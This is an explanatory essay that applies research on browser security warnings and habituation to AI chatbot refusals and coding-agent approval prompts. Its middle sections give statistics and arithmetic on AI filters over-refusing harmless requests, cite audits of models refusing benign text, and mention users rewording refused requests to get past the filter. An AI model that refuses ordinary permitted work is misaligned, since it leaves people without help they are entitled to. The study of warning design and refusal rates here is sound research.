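To find out what users were thinking, the team showed online workers screenshots of the warning and asked what they would do. Among those asked about their own behaviour, 37% said they would continue to YouTube and 3% said they would continue to an obscure blog. Across all versions, 34% thought that continuing to YouTube would most likely infect their computer, compared with 77% for the blog. One participant wrote about YouTube, "I'd assume that the malware block is in error." The choices were hypothetical, so the percentages don't show how often people would proceed in practice, but the gap between the two sites was large in every version.

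The warning already contained a sentence saying that a site could be dangerous even if the user had visited it safely before. Either people didn't read it or it didn't persuade them. One version of the survey let participants open pages with more information, but those who opened them proceeded just as often as everyone else. Some of them complained that the general security guide was too long or too vague. Almuhimedi and colleagues recommended a separate warning for well-known sites that acknowledges the site is usually safe and explains that attackers have temporarily compromised it.

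What other people say about a warning may also affect whether users heed it. On 4 February 2013, a problem with an advertising network caused malware warnings on several major news sites. The advertising company called them a false alarm, news outlets repeated this, and users clicked through 15% of that day's warnings. Five days later, a similar incident affected sites including YouTube, but the press and social media urged people to heed the warning, and users clicked through 8%. The rate was 15% just before and after the second incident, so it seems more likely that the advice made people more careful than that the denial made them less careful, though two days are too few to be sure.

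When an AI refuses a request, users often think the refusal is a mistake because they trust their own intentions. A security engineer testing their own company's server knows what the exploit is for, much as the YouTube visitor knows that YouTube has always been safe. The engineer has better evidence, because people know their own intentions better than the state of someone else's website. But the refusal may still be correct, because some rules prohibit a request regardless of who makes it or why.

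A stricter block wouldn't necessarily persuade users who think it is a mistake. Google let users click through malware warnings partly because it worried that someone who thought the warning was wrong would open the site in another browser or turn off the protection.

### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time

A user who suspects that a refusal is a mistake may be right even if the filter is very accurate. For example, a chatbot might receive a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its filter refuses 95% of the harmful requests and only 0.5% of the harmless ones, it will refuse 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones. Only 950 of the 5,945 refusals, or 16%, would be correct.

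The general formula is

share of refusals that are correct = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, s is the share of harmful requests that the filter refuses, and f is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes and the others stay the same.

| Harmful requests (p) | Harmful requests refused (s) | Harmless requests refused (f) | Refusals that are correct |
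|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 2% |

Catching every harmful request barely raises the share of refusals that are correct, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1 and account for almost all the mistakes. For half of all refusals to be correct in this example, the filter would have to refuse fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests.

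Most people who reword a refused request may then have a legitimate reason. Suppose each refused request came from a different person and all 950 people with harmful requests tried again. If more than 950 of the 4,995 people with harmless requests (19%) also tried again, they would still be the majority.

The average combines topics with very different values of p. Requests for bomb instructions have a much higher p than requests for spreadsheet help, so someone who asks how to build a bomb can't cite the 16% figure to argue that the refusal was probably wrong.

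For an individual user, the share of refusals that are wrong can be even higher than average. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get about 36 wrong refusals a year if 0.5% of harmless requests were refused, and no correct ones. All of that person's refusals would be false positives, as Herley said of certificate errors. In practice, wrong refusals are probably concentrated among people who work on subjects like security and biology, and someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday poems may never see one.

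The company may still be right to keep the filter on. In the example, the filter wrongly refuses about five harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests could help someone attack a hospital's computers, even though most of the people who see a refusal have grounds for complaint.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

The audit by Dai and colleagues gives some idea of real values for f. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 3.9% of requests to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues were refused. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, which fits OpenAI's stated aim for it to refuse fewer requests. In early September 2025, though, GPT-5 started refusing to repeat text about medication abortion.

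If f were 1.2% in the example above, 7% of refusals would be correct, and at 3.9%, about 2% would be. Those shares are probably too low for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose social issues, including 20 topics heavily censored in China, and requests for things like recipes should get fewer refusals. The rates also describe models from the summer of 2025, so they may be out of date.

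Some of these refusals may not be over-refusals in the strict sense, which means refusing a request that the filter's own rules allow. DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, often refused text on topics that are politically sensitive in China, where the law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values". A user may find such a refusal absurd, but the filter may be working as the company intended. People can therefore calculate very different error rates from the same refusals, depending on whether they apply the company's rules or their own.

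### Whether wrong refusals make people distrust correct ones

Research on alarms makes this plausible, and there are hints of it in browsers. Some participants in a survey by Almuhimedi and colleagues confused the malware warning, which is rarely wrong, with the certificate warning, which often is. One dismissed the malware warning because "sometimes the internet browser doesn't have the right certificate". The researchers worried that false certificate warnings were making people take malware warnings less seriously, and Google changed the colour of the certificate warning to help people tell the two apart. Chatbot users could make the same mistake if a copyright block and a refusal to help with a cyberattack look alike.

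But the survey didn't test whether seeing false certificate warnings had caused anyone to ignore a correct malware warning. Dai and colleagues couldn't test for a similar effect with AI refusals, because they sent their requests automatically and had no users whose trust could change.

A direct test would randomly assign some users to receive wrong refusals and then compare how everyone reacts to a correct one. It would also need a group that received just as many refusals, all of them correct, because habituation (a weakening response to anything repeated) could make people pay less attention without changing what they believe. Comparing users who have had many wrong refusals with those who have had few wouldn't work, because the first group probably sends more borderline requests and may be more determined to get answers for that reason alone.

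Distrust would make little difference to someone planning a cyberattack, who has a reason to reword the request even if they think the filter is right. It could matter more to someone who doesn't realise they are in danger. If a person asks how to mix two cleaning products and the model declines because the mixture gives off a poisonous gas, a history of wrong refusals could lead them to assume this one is wrong too.

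## What repetition does to attention and patience

After seeing fifty refusals, a user may skip the next one without reading it, or read it and get angry. People often call this "warning fatigue", but the phrase covers several processes, and a change that helps with one may do nothing for another.

### Habituation, fatigue, distrust and reactance

Suppose a chatbot refuses our security engineer's requests several times a day. After a while the engineer may stop taking in the notice because it looks the same as all the others (habituation). Late in the day they may be too tired to read anything carefully, including their own code (fatigue). They may read the notice and decide it's wrong because earlier ones were wrong (learned distrust, or the cry-wolf effect). Or they may understand the notice and try again because they dislike a chatbot telling them what to do. Psychologists call this reactance,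 the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom.

All four can look the same in a chat log, because in each case the engineer tries again a few seconds later. Researchers can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Process | What happens to the user | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Pays less attention to a familiar message | Attention returns when the message looks different |
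| Fatigue | Pays less attention to everything | Attention stays low even for something completely new |
| Learned distrust | Reads the message but doesn't believe it | The reaction depends on how often earlier messages were right, whatever they looked like |
| Reactance | Resents the message and pushes back | A bossy message provokes more resistance than a neutral one with the same information |

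A night's rest reduces both habituation and fatigue, so it is a poor way to tell them apart. Unlike them, reactance doesn't need repetition. A single rude refusal could provoke it, though a long series of polite ones might too.

Irritation may make people reject security messages. Indiana University's *Fear as a Complex Emotion* (2025) describes a study in which security notifications on phones made people feel afraid and irritated at the same time. People who were more afraid than irritated were more likely to accept the recommendation, and those who were more irritated were more likely to reject it. The balance depended on how capable people felt and what they were doing when the notification arrived. An AI refusal often concerns a danger to somebody else, so the user may have no fear to offset the irritation.

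### Habituation in the brain

For a long time, researchers mostly inferred habituation from behaviour. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists several examples. In one 2012 experiment, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those who did later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. They may have been right, but people aren't very good at explaining their own inattention.

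In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues measured habituation more directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity. When people saw the same image repeatedly, activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply. It fell for pictures of ordinary software as well as for security warnings, but more steeply for the warnings. The researchers concluded that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works and doesn't mean that users are lazy or careless.

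Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, tested a possible remedy, a warning that changes its appearance each time it is shown. With ordinary warnings, visual processing dropped steeply after a single repeat and had fallen a long way after 13 exposures, according to EEJournal's *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015). People habituated substantially less to polymorphic warnings, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that used mouse cursor movements as a sign of attention.

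A drop in brain activity doesn't have to mean worse decisions. Someone who recognises a phishing warning at a glance may close the page without rereading it, and their brain would show the same drop as that of someone who has stopped caring. Vance and colleagues made this point about their own team's earlier work, and added that people in a scanner study see far more warnings in an hour than anyone does in normal life. So they ran two longer experiments, which measured attention over a week and behaviour over three weeks, respectively.

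### A week in the scanner

In the week-long experiment, 15 people came to the laboratory at the same time each day for five consecutive days. In each session they lay in the scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each, while a camera tracked their eyes. Of the images, 160 were security warnings, which participants rated for severity. Twenty of the warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty also appeared four times a day, but each time with a different change: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. When the team had tested 12 kinds of change on an earlier group, these four held attention best.

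Attention to the warnings fell within each day and across the week. People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. In the brain scans, this recovery was clear on most mornings but no longer detectable on the fifth day.

Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly than attention to the unchanging ones. The researchers had also expected it to recover better overnight, but it did not. To separate habituation from tiredness, they showed participants 20 new software images each day. If participants had merely been tired, their responses to the new images should have fallen too.

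### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

In the longer experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to use it on their own Android phones every weekday for three weeks. Each day the students chose three apps out of ten, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. Four were alarming: charging purchases to the student's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling the student's browsing data.

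The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of those four permissions, and made them pass a quiz on the list. They hid their connection to the store so that the apps would seem like a real danger. They also warned the students that they could lose their course credit if they recommended too many risky apps. The students therefore knew the rule and had a reason to follow it, so they only had to keep reading the warnings.

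Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for at least seven days. They saw 7,248 warnings, slightly under five each per day, and 2,695 of these contained a risky permission. At the start, students heeded 87% of the risky warnings. After three weeks, the students whose warnings always looked the same heeded 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing heeded 76%.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds that a student would heed a risky warning by about 2.7% if the warnings looked the same and by about 1.2% if they changed. The average student saw around 70 warnings, so these small effects added up. Students were also more likely to heed a risky warning after a day or more without any, although that result was borderline.

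Learned distrust alone doesn't seem to explain why students ignored repeated warnings. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have concluded that the warnings didn't signal real danger. But Vance and colleagues replied that this was equally true of both groups, and the students whose warnings changed in appearance, such as with a red background or an animation, still kept heeding them much more often.

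The argument applies to the difference between the groups, but not to the whole decline. Among students who saw changing warnings, the rate of heeding them still fell by 11 percentage points. Some of that drop could be habituation that the changes didn't prevent, and some could be distrust, boredom with the task, or a growing suspicion that nobody would take away their course credit.

These results seem to conflict with the survey by Reeder and colleagues, who asked people about real browser warnings and did not find habituation to be a major problem. The most likely explanation is that most people rarely see browser warnings, while the students saw about 24 permission warnings in a working week, two-thirds of them harmless. Habituation depends on exposure, so it could be a serious problem for a message that appears five times a day but a minor one for a message that appears once a month.

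*Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, tested the effect of frequency by showing each person a dialog box at one of four rates and then changing its text. According to the review by Vance and colleagues, higher frequency cut the proportion of people who immediately noticed the change to about a third. In an earlier experiment that showed people a long, rapid series of identical boxes, only 14% noticed immediately.

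### Habituation to one message can spread to another

Android users receive about 26 notifications a day on average, most of them unrelated to security. People who get used to dismissing these may also dismiss a similar-looking security warning they have never seen before, an effect neuroscientists call generalisation.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this on 600 online workers in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019). The workers looked at pictures of Batman on what they believed were random websites, and had ten seconds to classify each as a cartoon or a photograph. Mistakes appeared to reduce their bonus. After each picture, a small box showed how they were doing, and they had to click "continue" to close it.

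A security message then appeared in place of the usual box. Half of the workers saw it after the first picture, before they had seen any boxes, and the other half saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14. The message was either one of four that Firefox users might really see or a picture of a yellow duck.

| Message | Similar to the usual box? | Effect of having dismissed 14 boxes |
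|---|---|---|
| A website asks for the user's location | Very | Click-through rose from about 25% to about 46% |
| A website asks to install a browser add-on | Fairly | Click-through rose from about 25% to about 39% |
| Firefox asks whether to save a program | No | No detectable change |
| Firefox asks whether to open a spreadsheet containing macros (small programs) | No | No detectable change |

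The duck was there to test for fatigue. Workers moved their mouse cursors at about the same speed whether they saw the duck early or late, but moved them faster across security messages that came late. If they had simply been tired by the fifteenth picture, or had got used to dismissing whatever came up, they should have sped up on the duck too. The effect took little repetition, since the time workers spent on the usual box stopped falling after about four showings.

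The experiment has some weaknesses. The four messages differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked, so people may have been more careful about saving a program because they thought it more dangerous. The result for the add-on message was borderline. Vance and colleagues mention that workers might have become more absorbed in the task, or learned where to click. The duck doesn't rule out that workers learned where to click, because knowing where the "continue" button is helps only with messages with a similar layout.

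A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and another fMRI experiment. They showed that habituation spreads less if warnings look different from everyday notifications or require a different action, such as dragging a slider instead of clicking a button. The paper also argues that habituation can spread even when people consciously know that a warning is different from a notification.

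Software companies usually want a product to look consistent, and chatbots are more uniform than most. A refusal written by the model appears in the same font and the same place as every other answer. It may also sound like the routine cautions that chatbots add to answers about medicine or law. If people have learned to skip those cautions, they could also skip the reason for a refusal. This is only a prediction, because nobody in these experiments used a chatbot, but it would be easy to test by showing some users refusals in a distinctive box.

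### How well the remedies work, and for how long

Changing a warning's appearance has the best evidence behind it, but only over short periods. The changes slowed habituation for five days in the scanner and for three weeks on students' phones. The phone study used 16 versions, with a new set of four every four days, but students still heeded the warnings less over time. An AI company would need the effect to last for years, and it might run out of versions or irritate its users. Bonnie Anderson, one of the researchers, told BYU News that even a few variations can help over time, and that the trick is to get people to pay attention "without being annoyed".

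Models already vary the wording of their refusals, but the security warning experiments tested changes in colour, symbols and movement, so they don't show whether varied wording has the same effect. Varied wording could also mislead people. If the same request gets a differently worded refusal each time, a user may reasonably think that the reason has changed or that the system is deciding at random.

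Showing fewer warnings deals with the cause of habituation. Korka and colleagues cite another Microsoft guideline, that a warning should interrupt people only when they absolutely need to be involved. Chrome's developers have tried to follow a similar principle in their plan to warn people about unencrypted websites, whose traffic an attacker on the network can read or change. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced in October 2025 that Chrome would start asking users for permission before opening such a site. The developers planned to make this the default for everyone in October 2026, after turning it on that April for more than a billion people who had chosen extra protection.

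Around 95% to 99% of page visits in Chrome already used encryption, although only 84% did on Linux. But people visit so many pages that a warning on every unencrypted visit would be a constant nuisance. To reduce the number of warnings, Chrome doesn't repeat them for sites the user visits regularly. By default, it also doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, which are harder for outsiders to attack.

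In a trial with a small percentage of users, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. That is far fewer than the 24 a week in the student experiment, so habituation should be much slower, though the trial did not measure attention. The exceptions also carry a risk, since an attacker could still intercept traffic to an unencrypted site that the user visits every day.

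An AI company can't copy this approach exactly. Chrome can stop warning about a familiar site because the user has already seen the warning and accepted the risk. If a filter blocks a request for help with a cyberattack, the company can't allow the request next time just because the user has already seen the notice. It can reduce refusals by making fewer mistakes or by answering the safe part of a request.

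Better timing can also help. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good*, asked 24 people in a scanner to respond to permission warnings. Participants disregarded 22.9% of the warnings while keeping a seven-digit code in mind. They disregarded 8.8% when the warning came between memory tasks, about the same as the 7.4% when they had nothing else to do. The researchers then worked with Google's engineers to test a Chrome message about unwanted software on 856 online workers. They reported that it also helped to show the message at a quieter moment, such as just after a video, rather than at a busy one, such as while someone was typing.

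The results don't show whether good timing keeps working after people have seen the same message many times. Good timing also helps only with messages that can be delayed. A chatbot's refusal usually arrives at a fairly good moment anyway, because the user has finished typing and is waiting for an answer. The moment is worse when a filter cuts off an answer halfway through, because the user is reading and already has part of what they wanted.

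### What happens when an AI refuses more often

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of refusals affects people's satisfaction. In February 2026 they recruited 600 people in the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, one at a time. After each question, an AI's answer appeared as if the system were typing it. The researchers had prepared all the answers with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

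Some answers were correct, some were hallucinations (false answers that sound plausible), and some were refusals. The researchers divided the participants into five groups:

| Group | Refusals | Correct answers | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Few refusals, without explanations | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Few refusals, with explanations | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| More refusals, without explanations | 4 | 7 | 7 |
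| More refusals, with explanations | 4 | 7 | 7 |

When the AI refused without an explanation, it said only that it couldn't answer the question. When it explained a refusal, it added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Unlike the refusals a safety filter produces, these were about missing knowledge. The AI never told participants that their requests broke a rule, so they had little cause for reactance.

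After each answer, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They liked correct answers best, then hallucinations, and refusals least, even though they could tell to some extent that the hallucinations were less accurate. When there were two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

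Nahar and colleagues compared each group's average rating and did not track how ratings changed from one refusal to the next, so their result does not prove that people get tired of explanations. The averages suggest that ratings depended on more than how many refusals a person had already seen. If nothing else mattered, the first two refusals in the four-refusal group should have averaged about 1.91, the same as in the two-refusal group. For all four to average 1.41, the last two would then have to average 0.91, which is below the lowest possible rating of 1.

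So wear from one refusal to the next can't account for the whole gap. Chance may have made the gap look bigger. The spacing may matter too, since four refusals in 18 answers come closer together than two. Participants may also have noticed the repeated wording. Someone with two refusals saw each of the two explanations once, while someone with four saw each twice, and an explanation may sound less sincere the second time.

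Comparing how the two groups rated their first explanation would help to separate these possibilities, because participants in the four-refusal group couldn't yet have known that they would get more refusals than the other group. Repetition would be the likely cause if they rated the first explanation as highly as the other group did and later ones lower, but not if they already rated the first one lower.

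The study can't show whether refusals without explanations wear people down, either. People rated those refusals near the bottom of the scale after seeing only two, so the ratings could hardly fall further.

Refusals did little to lower people's overall opinion of the AI. After all 18 answers, participants rated its competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and similar qualities, and the five groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Refusals also made no difference to how accurate people thought the other answers were. Participants took the refusals as a sign of neither care nor incompetence.

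People who strongly disliked uncertainty were an exception. They rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse than others at telling hallucinations from correct answers, so they were among those most likely to be misled by an AI that never refuses.

This apparent patience may not carry over to everyday use. The session took about 17 minutes, and participants hadn't chosen the questions and had no use for the answers, so they lost nothing when the chatbot refused. They also couldn't argue with a refusal or try again. An engineer with a deadline might think much less of a chatbot after four refusals in 18 requests.

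### Habituation to a hard block

In the warning experiments, people who had stopped paying attention clicked through without reading. A refusal has no button to click, so inattention to refusals must show up in other ways.

A user might stop reading at "I can't help with that" and miss the rest, which often includes something useful, such as a safer way to reach the same goal, general information on the subject, or a link to a programme for verified professionals. This matters most when the reason for the refusal changes, because someone who has seen many refusals about copyright may not notice that the latest one contains a warning about poisonous gas.

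A user might also resend the request automatically, or add a stock phrase such as "this is for research" before finding out what the objection was. Automatic resending may be a learned habit rather than a sign of habituation, because a chatbot may answer a request it refused a minute earlier, and users can learn that trying again sometimes works. If it is a learned habit, people whose resends have worked should do it more often. If it comes from habituation, it should become more common with every refusal a person sees, even if resending has never worked for them.

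An AI company could look for habituation by measuring how soon users send their next message and whether it relates to the reason in the notice. Speed alone is not enough, because an experienced user may understand a familiar notice in a second. A better test would copy the dialog-box experiments by changing one important detail after a user had seen several similar refusals. The company could, for instance, add a one-click offer of help and compare how many of these users accept it with how many accept it on their first refusal.

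### Coding agents and the approve button

AI coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, do have something like a "proceed" button. Before an agent deletes a file or installs software, it can ask the user to approve or reject the action. These requests resemble the permission warnings in the student experiment, and a long coding task can produce many of them.

The share of requests that users approve is a poor measure of their attention. If one request in 50 is dangerous, a user who reads every request carefully should reject the dangerous ones and approve the other 98%, while a user who reads nothing will approve 100%. A high approval rate can therefore reflect habituation, but a company should also expect one if its agent mostly asks to do sensible things.

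The student experiment avoided this problem because the researchers knew which permissions were risky and counted only those. A company could test its own staff the same way by occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly forbidden request and recording whether people caught it. If staff caught fewer each week, and changing how the requests looked brought the number back up, habituation would be the likely reason.

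Timing may be a bigger problem for coding agents than for chatbots, because users often turn to something else while an agent works, and a permission request is then likely to interrupt them. In the scanner study, people disregarded warnings more than twice as often while remembering a seven-digit number, and someone halfway through writing an email is probably just as distracted.

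## Which warning designs change behaviour

Varying a warning's appearance slows habituation, but a warning also has to work the first time someone sees it. Google's researchers ran several large experiments on Chrome's certificate warning because users were clicking through it about 70% of the time. Some of the changes made almost no difference, and the most effective ones made it easier to leave the site than to proceed.

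AI companies can't copy those changes directly, because a chat refusal leaves the user with an empty text box instead of a pair of buttons.

### Pictures, styling and extra clicks

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues compared Chrome's usual certificate warning with six alternatives over ten days in August 2013. They recorded what users did after 130,754 warnings.

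| Warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| The same, with a picture of a policeman | 68.9% |
| The same, with a picture of a criminal | 66.5% |
| The same, with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| A copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| The copy, without Firefox's picture of a person | 55.9% |
| The copy, in Google's colours and button style | 55.8% |

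The researchers tested warnings with a picture of a policeman or a criminal staring straight at the user. They expected both pictures to lower the click-through rate, because psychologists had found that people behave more cooperatively near pictures of watching eyes. The criminal lowered it by 1.4 percentage points, which was statistically significant but too small to matter much, and the policeman didn't lower it. The researchers also expected a warning in Google's house style to blend in and get more click-throughs, but the style had no effect.

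Firefox's design lowered the rate by 12 points. The copy left out the real Firefox warning's final pop-up, where 15% of the people who reached it turned back. If Chrome users had done the same, the rate would have fallen by another 8 points, to about 48%. The uncertain 47% in Felt's slides probably came from this estimate. The researchers concluded that design explained between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers.

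Extra clicks did little to stop people once they had started. The copied warning took two clicks to bypass, and 98% of people who made the first click made the second. In the Firefox telemetry, Akhawe and Felt found that about 84% of people who made the first two clicks made the third. They suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that another click is unlikely to change it. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings fit this explanation. They took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, but Chrome users clicked through more often.

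However, the 98% and 84% figures leave out everyone who gave up before the first click, including anyone who couldn't find where to click. The difficulty of a step may also matter. Firefox's last step showed people technical details about the certificate and stopped more of them than a plain second click did.

These results give an AI company little reason to expect much from adding a red shield to its refusal notices. Asking users to confirm that they want to resend a refused request would probably stop few who had already decided to. The evidence on clicking may not apply to rewording a request, which is harder because the user has to think of something new to write. An identity check differs from both because it can stop even someone who is willing to make the effort.

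### Highlighting the safe choice

Chrome's next certificate warning was much more successful. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe the redesign in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They removed technical terms such as "certificate" and lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to about sixth or seventh. They made the button for leaving bright blue, as Google does for the main action in its other products. To proceed, users had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link. They call this approach "opinionated design", meaning that they use the page's appearance to recommend one of the choices.

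To separate the effect of the wording from that of the design, they tested four versions of the warning on people using pre-release copies of Chrome in the summer of 2014. Each version appeared 4,000 to 4,700 times.

| Text | Design | Users heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

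The new text alone added 1.2 points, and the new design added another 26. Yellow did worse than grey, although the researchers had thought it might work better because safety standards associate it with caution.

Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014. Ordinary users who shared their data heeded 37% of warnings before the release, 62% after it, and 61% around the end of the year. This steady rate makes it less likely that the warning worked only because it was new, but most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so they had seen only a few of the new ones by then.

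The experiment can't show which part of the design worked, because the researchers changed the button colours, the layout and the position of the link all at once. Hiding the link could also have made some people think they had no way to proceed. The researchers worried that these people might open the site in another browser, which Chrome would count as heeding the warning. They couldn't measure this, but they found no complaints in Chrome's help centre about a missing link.

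A refusal notice could copy half of this design by making the safe option prominent. For example, a chatbot that declines to write an exploit could show a large blue button offering to help fix the flaw instead. But it can't hide the risky option of retrying the request, because the user needs the text box for everything else and can still copy the refused request from the screen.

### Why people heed warnings they don't understand

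Felt and her colleagues cared more about whether people understood the warning than whether they heeded it, and they said they had failed to make it understood. They collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys that showed the text of five browser warnings in a plain layout.

One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking their email. The choices were that a hacker might read the email, which was correct, or that the computer might get malware. Correct answers rose from 37.7% with Chrome's old text to 49.2% with the new text, which is about what people would score by guessing. With the other browsers' warnings, between 36% and 39% answered correctly, so those warnings may have led people towards the wrong answer.

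Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% gave the correct answer, bank statements, with either the old or the new Chrome text. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer. People did better at judging when an attack was likely, rating one as more likely on a banking site than on a film site whichever warning they saw.

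The new text improved one kind of understanding by 11.5 points but barely changed behaviour, while the new design changed behaviour a great deal with the same text. This may be partly because people decide quickly. Chrome users made half of their decisions about certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds, which is enough time to notice a blue button but not to learn about network attacks. People who misunderstand a warning can also still act safely. Someone who wrongly believes that a hacker could read every file on their computer has even more reason to leave the site, and some shoppers in the phishing experiment obeyed the warning while still trusting the fake email.

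But a design like this also deters people when the warning is wrong. Most certificate warnings are probably false alarms, so many of the extra people who turned back may have given up on a safe site.

Understanding matters more after a refusal than after a security warning, because the security engineer has to choose between explaining whose server it is, applying for verified access and dropping the idea, and a blue button can't guide that choice. The wording of a refusal may also affect how people judge the chatbot, even if it has little effect on what they do.

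### Making people read the important part

A designer can try to slow down people who decide in two seconds. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested "attractors", which draw the user's eye to the most important line of a message. Some only highlighted the line, while others also blocked the risky button until the user had waited a few seconds, swiped the mouse across the line or typed it out.

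In the first experiment, 2,277 online workers who were supposedly reviewing games reached the researchers' site, which asked them to install a fake plug-in. The listed publisher was "Microsoft Corporation" for some workers and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 61% | 63% |
| Publisher's name highlighted in yellow on black | 39% | 65% |
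| User has to swipe across the name | 36% | 56% |
| User has to type the name | 32% | 60% |

People who saw the ordinary message installed the suspicious plug-in about as often as the genuine one. Making people type the name nearly halved suspicious installations and hardly affected genuine ones. Chrome's blue button can't produce this difference, because it encourages everyone to leave whether or not the danger is real.

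But some people noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. Of the 31 who typed the misspelt name and then installed the plug-in, 23 later picked that name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who noticed the problem and still went ahead often said their antivirus software would protect them.

Making people wait was less selective. In a second, smaller experiment, 573 people were asked to grant permissions to a game. With a five-second delay, 27% gave it access to all their files and 36% allowed it to store a harmless cookie. With a ten-second delay, the figures were 19% and 24%. The longer wait seems to have put people off granting either permission, though each group had fewer than 40 people.

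The third experiment tested whether the designs still worked after many repetitions. People repeatedly dismissed the same box until one line changed to an instruction that let them finish early. Only 14% of those who saw an ordinary box followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Yellow highlighting had worked well in the first experiment, but here it did no better than the ordinary box, at 15%. Swiping raised the figure to 58% and typing to 73%.

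The researchers then varied how many boxes people saw in their pop-up fatigue study, *Harder to Ignore?*. Swiping and typing worked just as well after many boxes as after a few. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the test for the ordinary box and the swipe in *Replication*, and got less encouraging results.

| Share who followed the new instruction | After 1 box | After 3 boxes | After 20 boxes |
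|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box, 2014 | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary box, 2019 | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swipe, 2014 | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Swipe, 2019 | 55% | 44% | 37% |

Swiping still worked better than the ordinary box at every level of repetition, but its effect clearly weakened in the newer study. People may learn to swipe without reading, just as they learn to click. In the 2013 study, the first swipe took a median of 37 seconds, but with practice, swiping took less than five.

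Busse and colleagues also suspected that people in these studies were careless because mistakes had no consequences. In an experiment with 1,236 people, some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each safe message they opened and lost the whole bonus if they opened one from an unknown sender. Everyone could collect the full bonus afterwards. The bonus reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Someone who tries again after an AI refusal usually has nothing to lose, so they are more like the participants who had no bonus.

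Coding agents could use forced attention, for example by making the user type a folder's name before the agent deletes it, although this would be tiresome if it happened often. In a chat, the company could ask users to pick the reason for the refusal from a short list before they send a similar request. That might help people who had misunderstood the refusal, but it would also slow down everyone whose request was harmless and show attackers what to disguise.

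### How long to remember a decision

Weinberger and Felt tested how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to trust a site with a faulty certificate. Remembering it for longer spares people who visit the site every day from repeated warnings, but it also prolongs the danger if the decision was a mistake.

The researchers randomly assigned Chrome users to one of six policies and recorded 1.6 million warnings. They couldn't tell which decisions were mistakes, so they measured "regret", defined as how often people who had clicked through a warning turned back when they saw it again.

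| Chrome remembers the decision for | Users heeded the warning | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarts | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

They accepted an increase in regret of up to five points, which made one week the best choice. Google introduced that policy in September 2015. Across the next 9.3 million warnings they examined, users heeded 72% and the regret rate was 18%. Chrome also discards the user's decision early if the site later shows a valid certificate, because that suggests the first warning may have come from an attack on one network.

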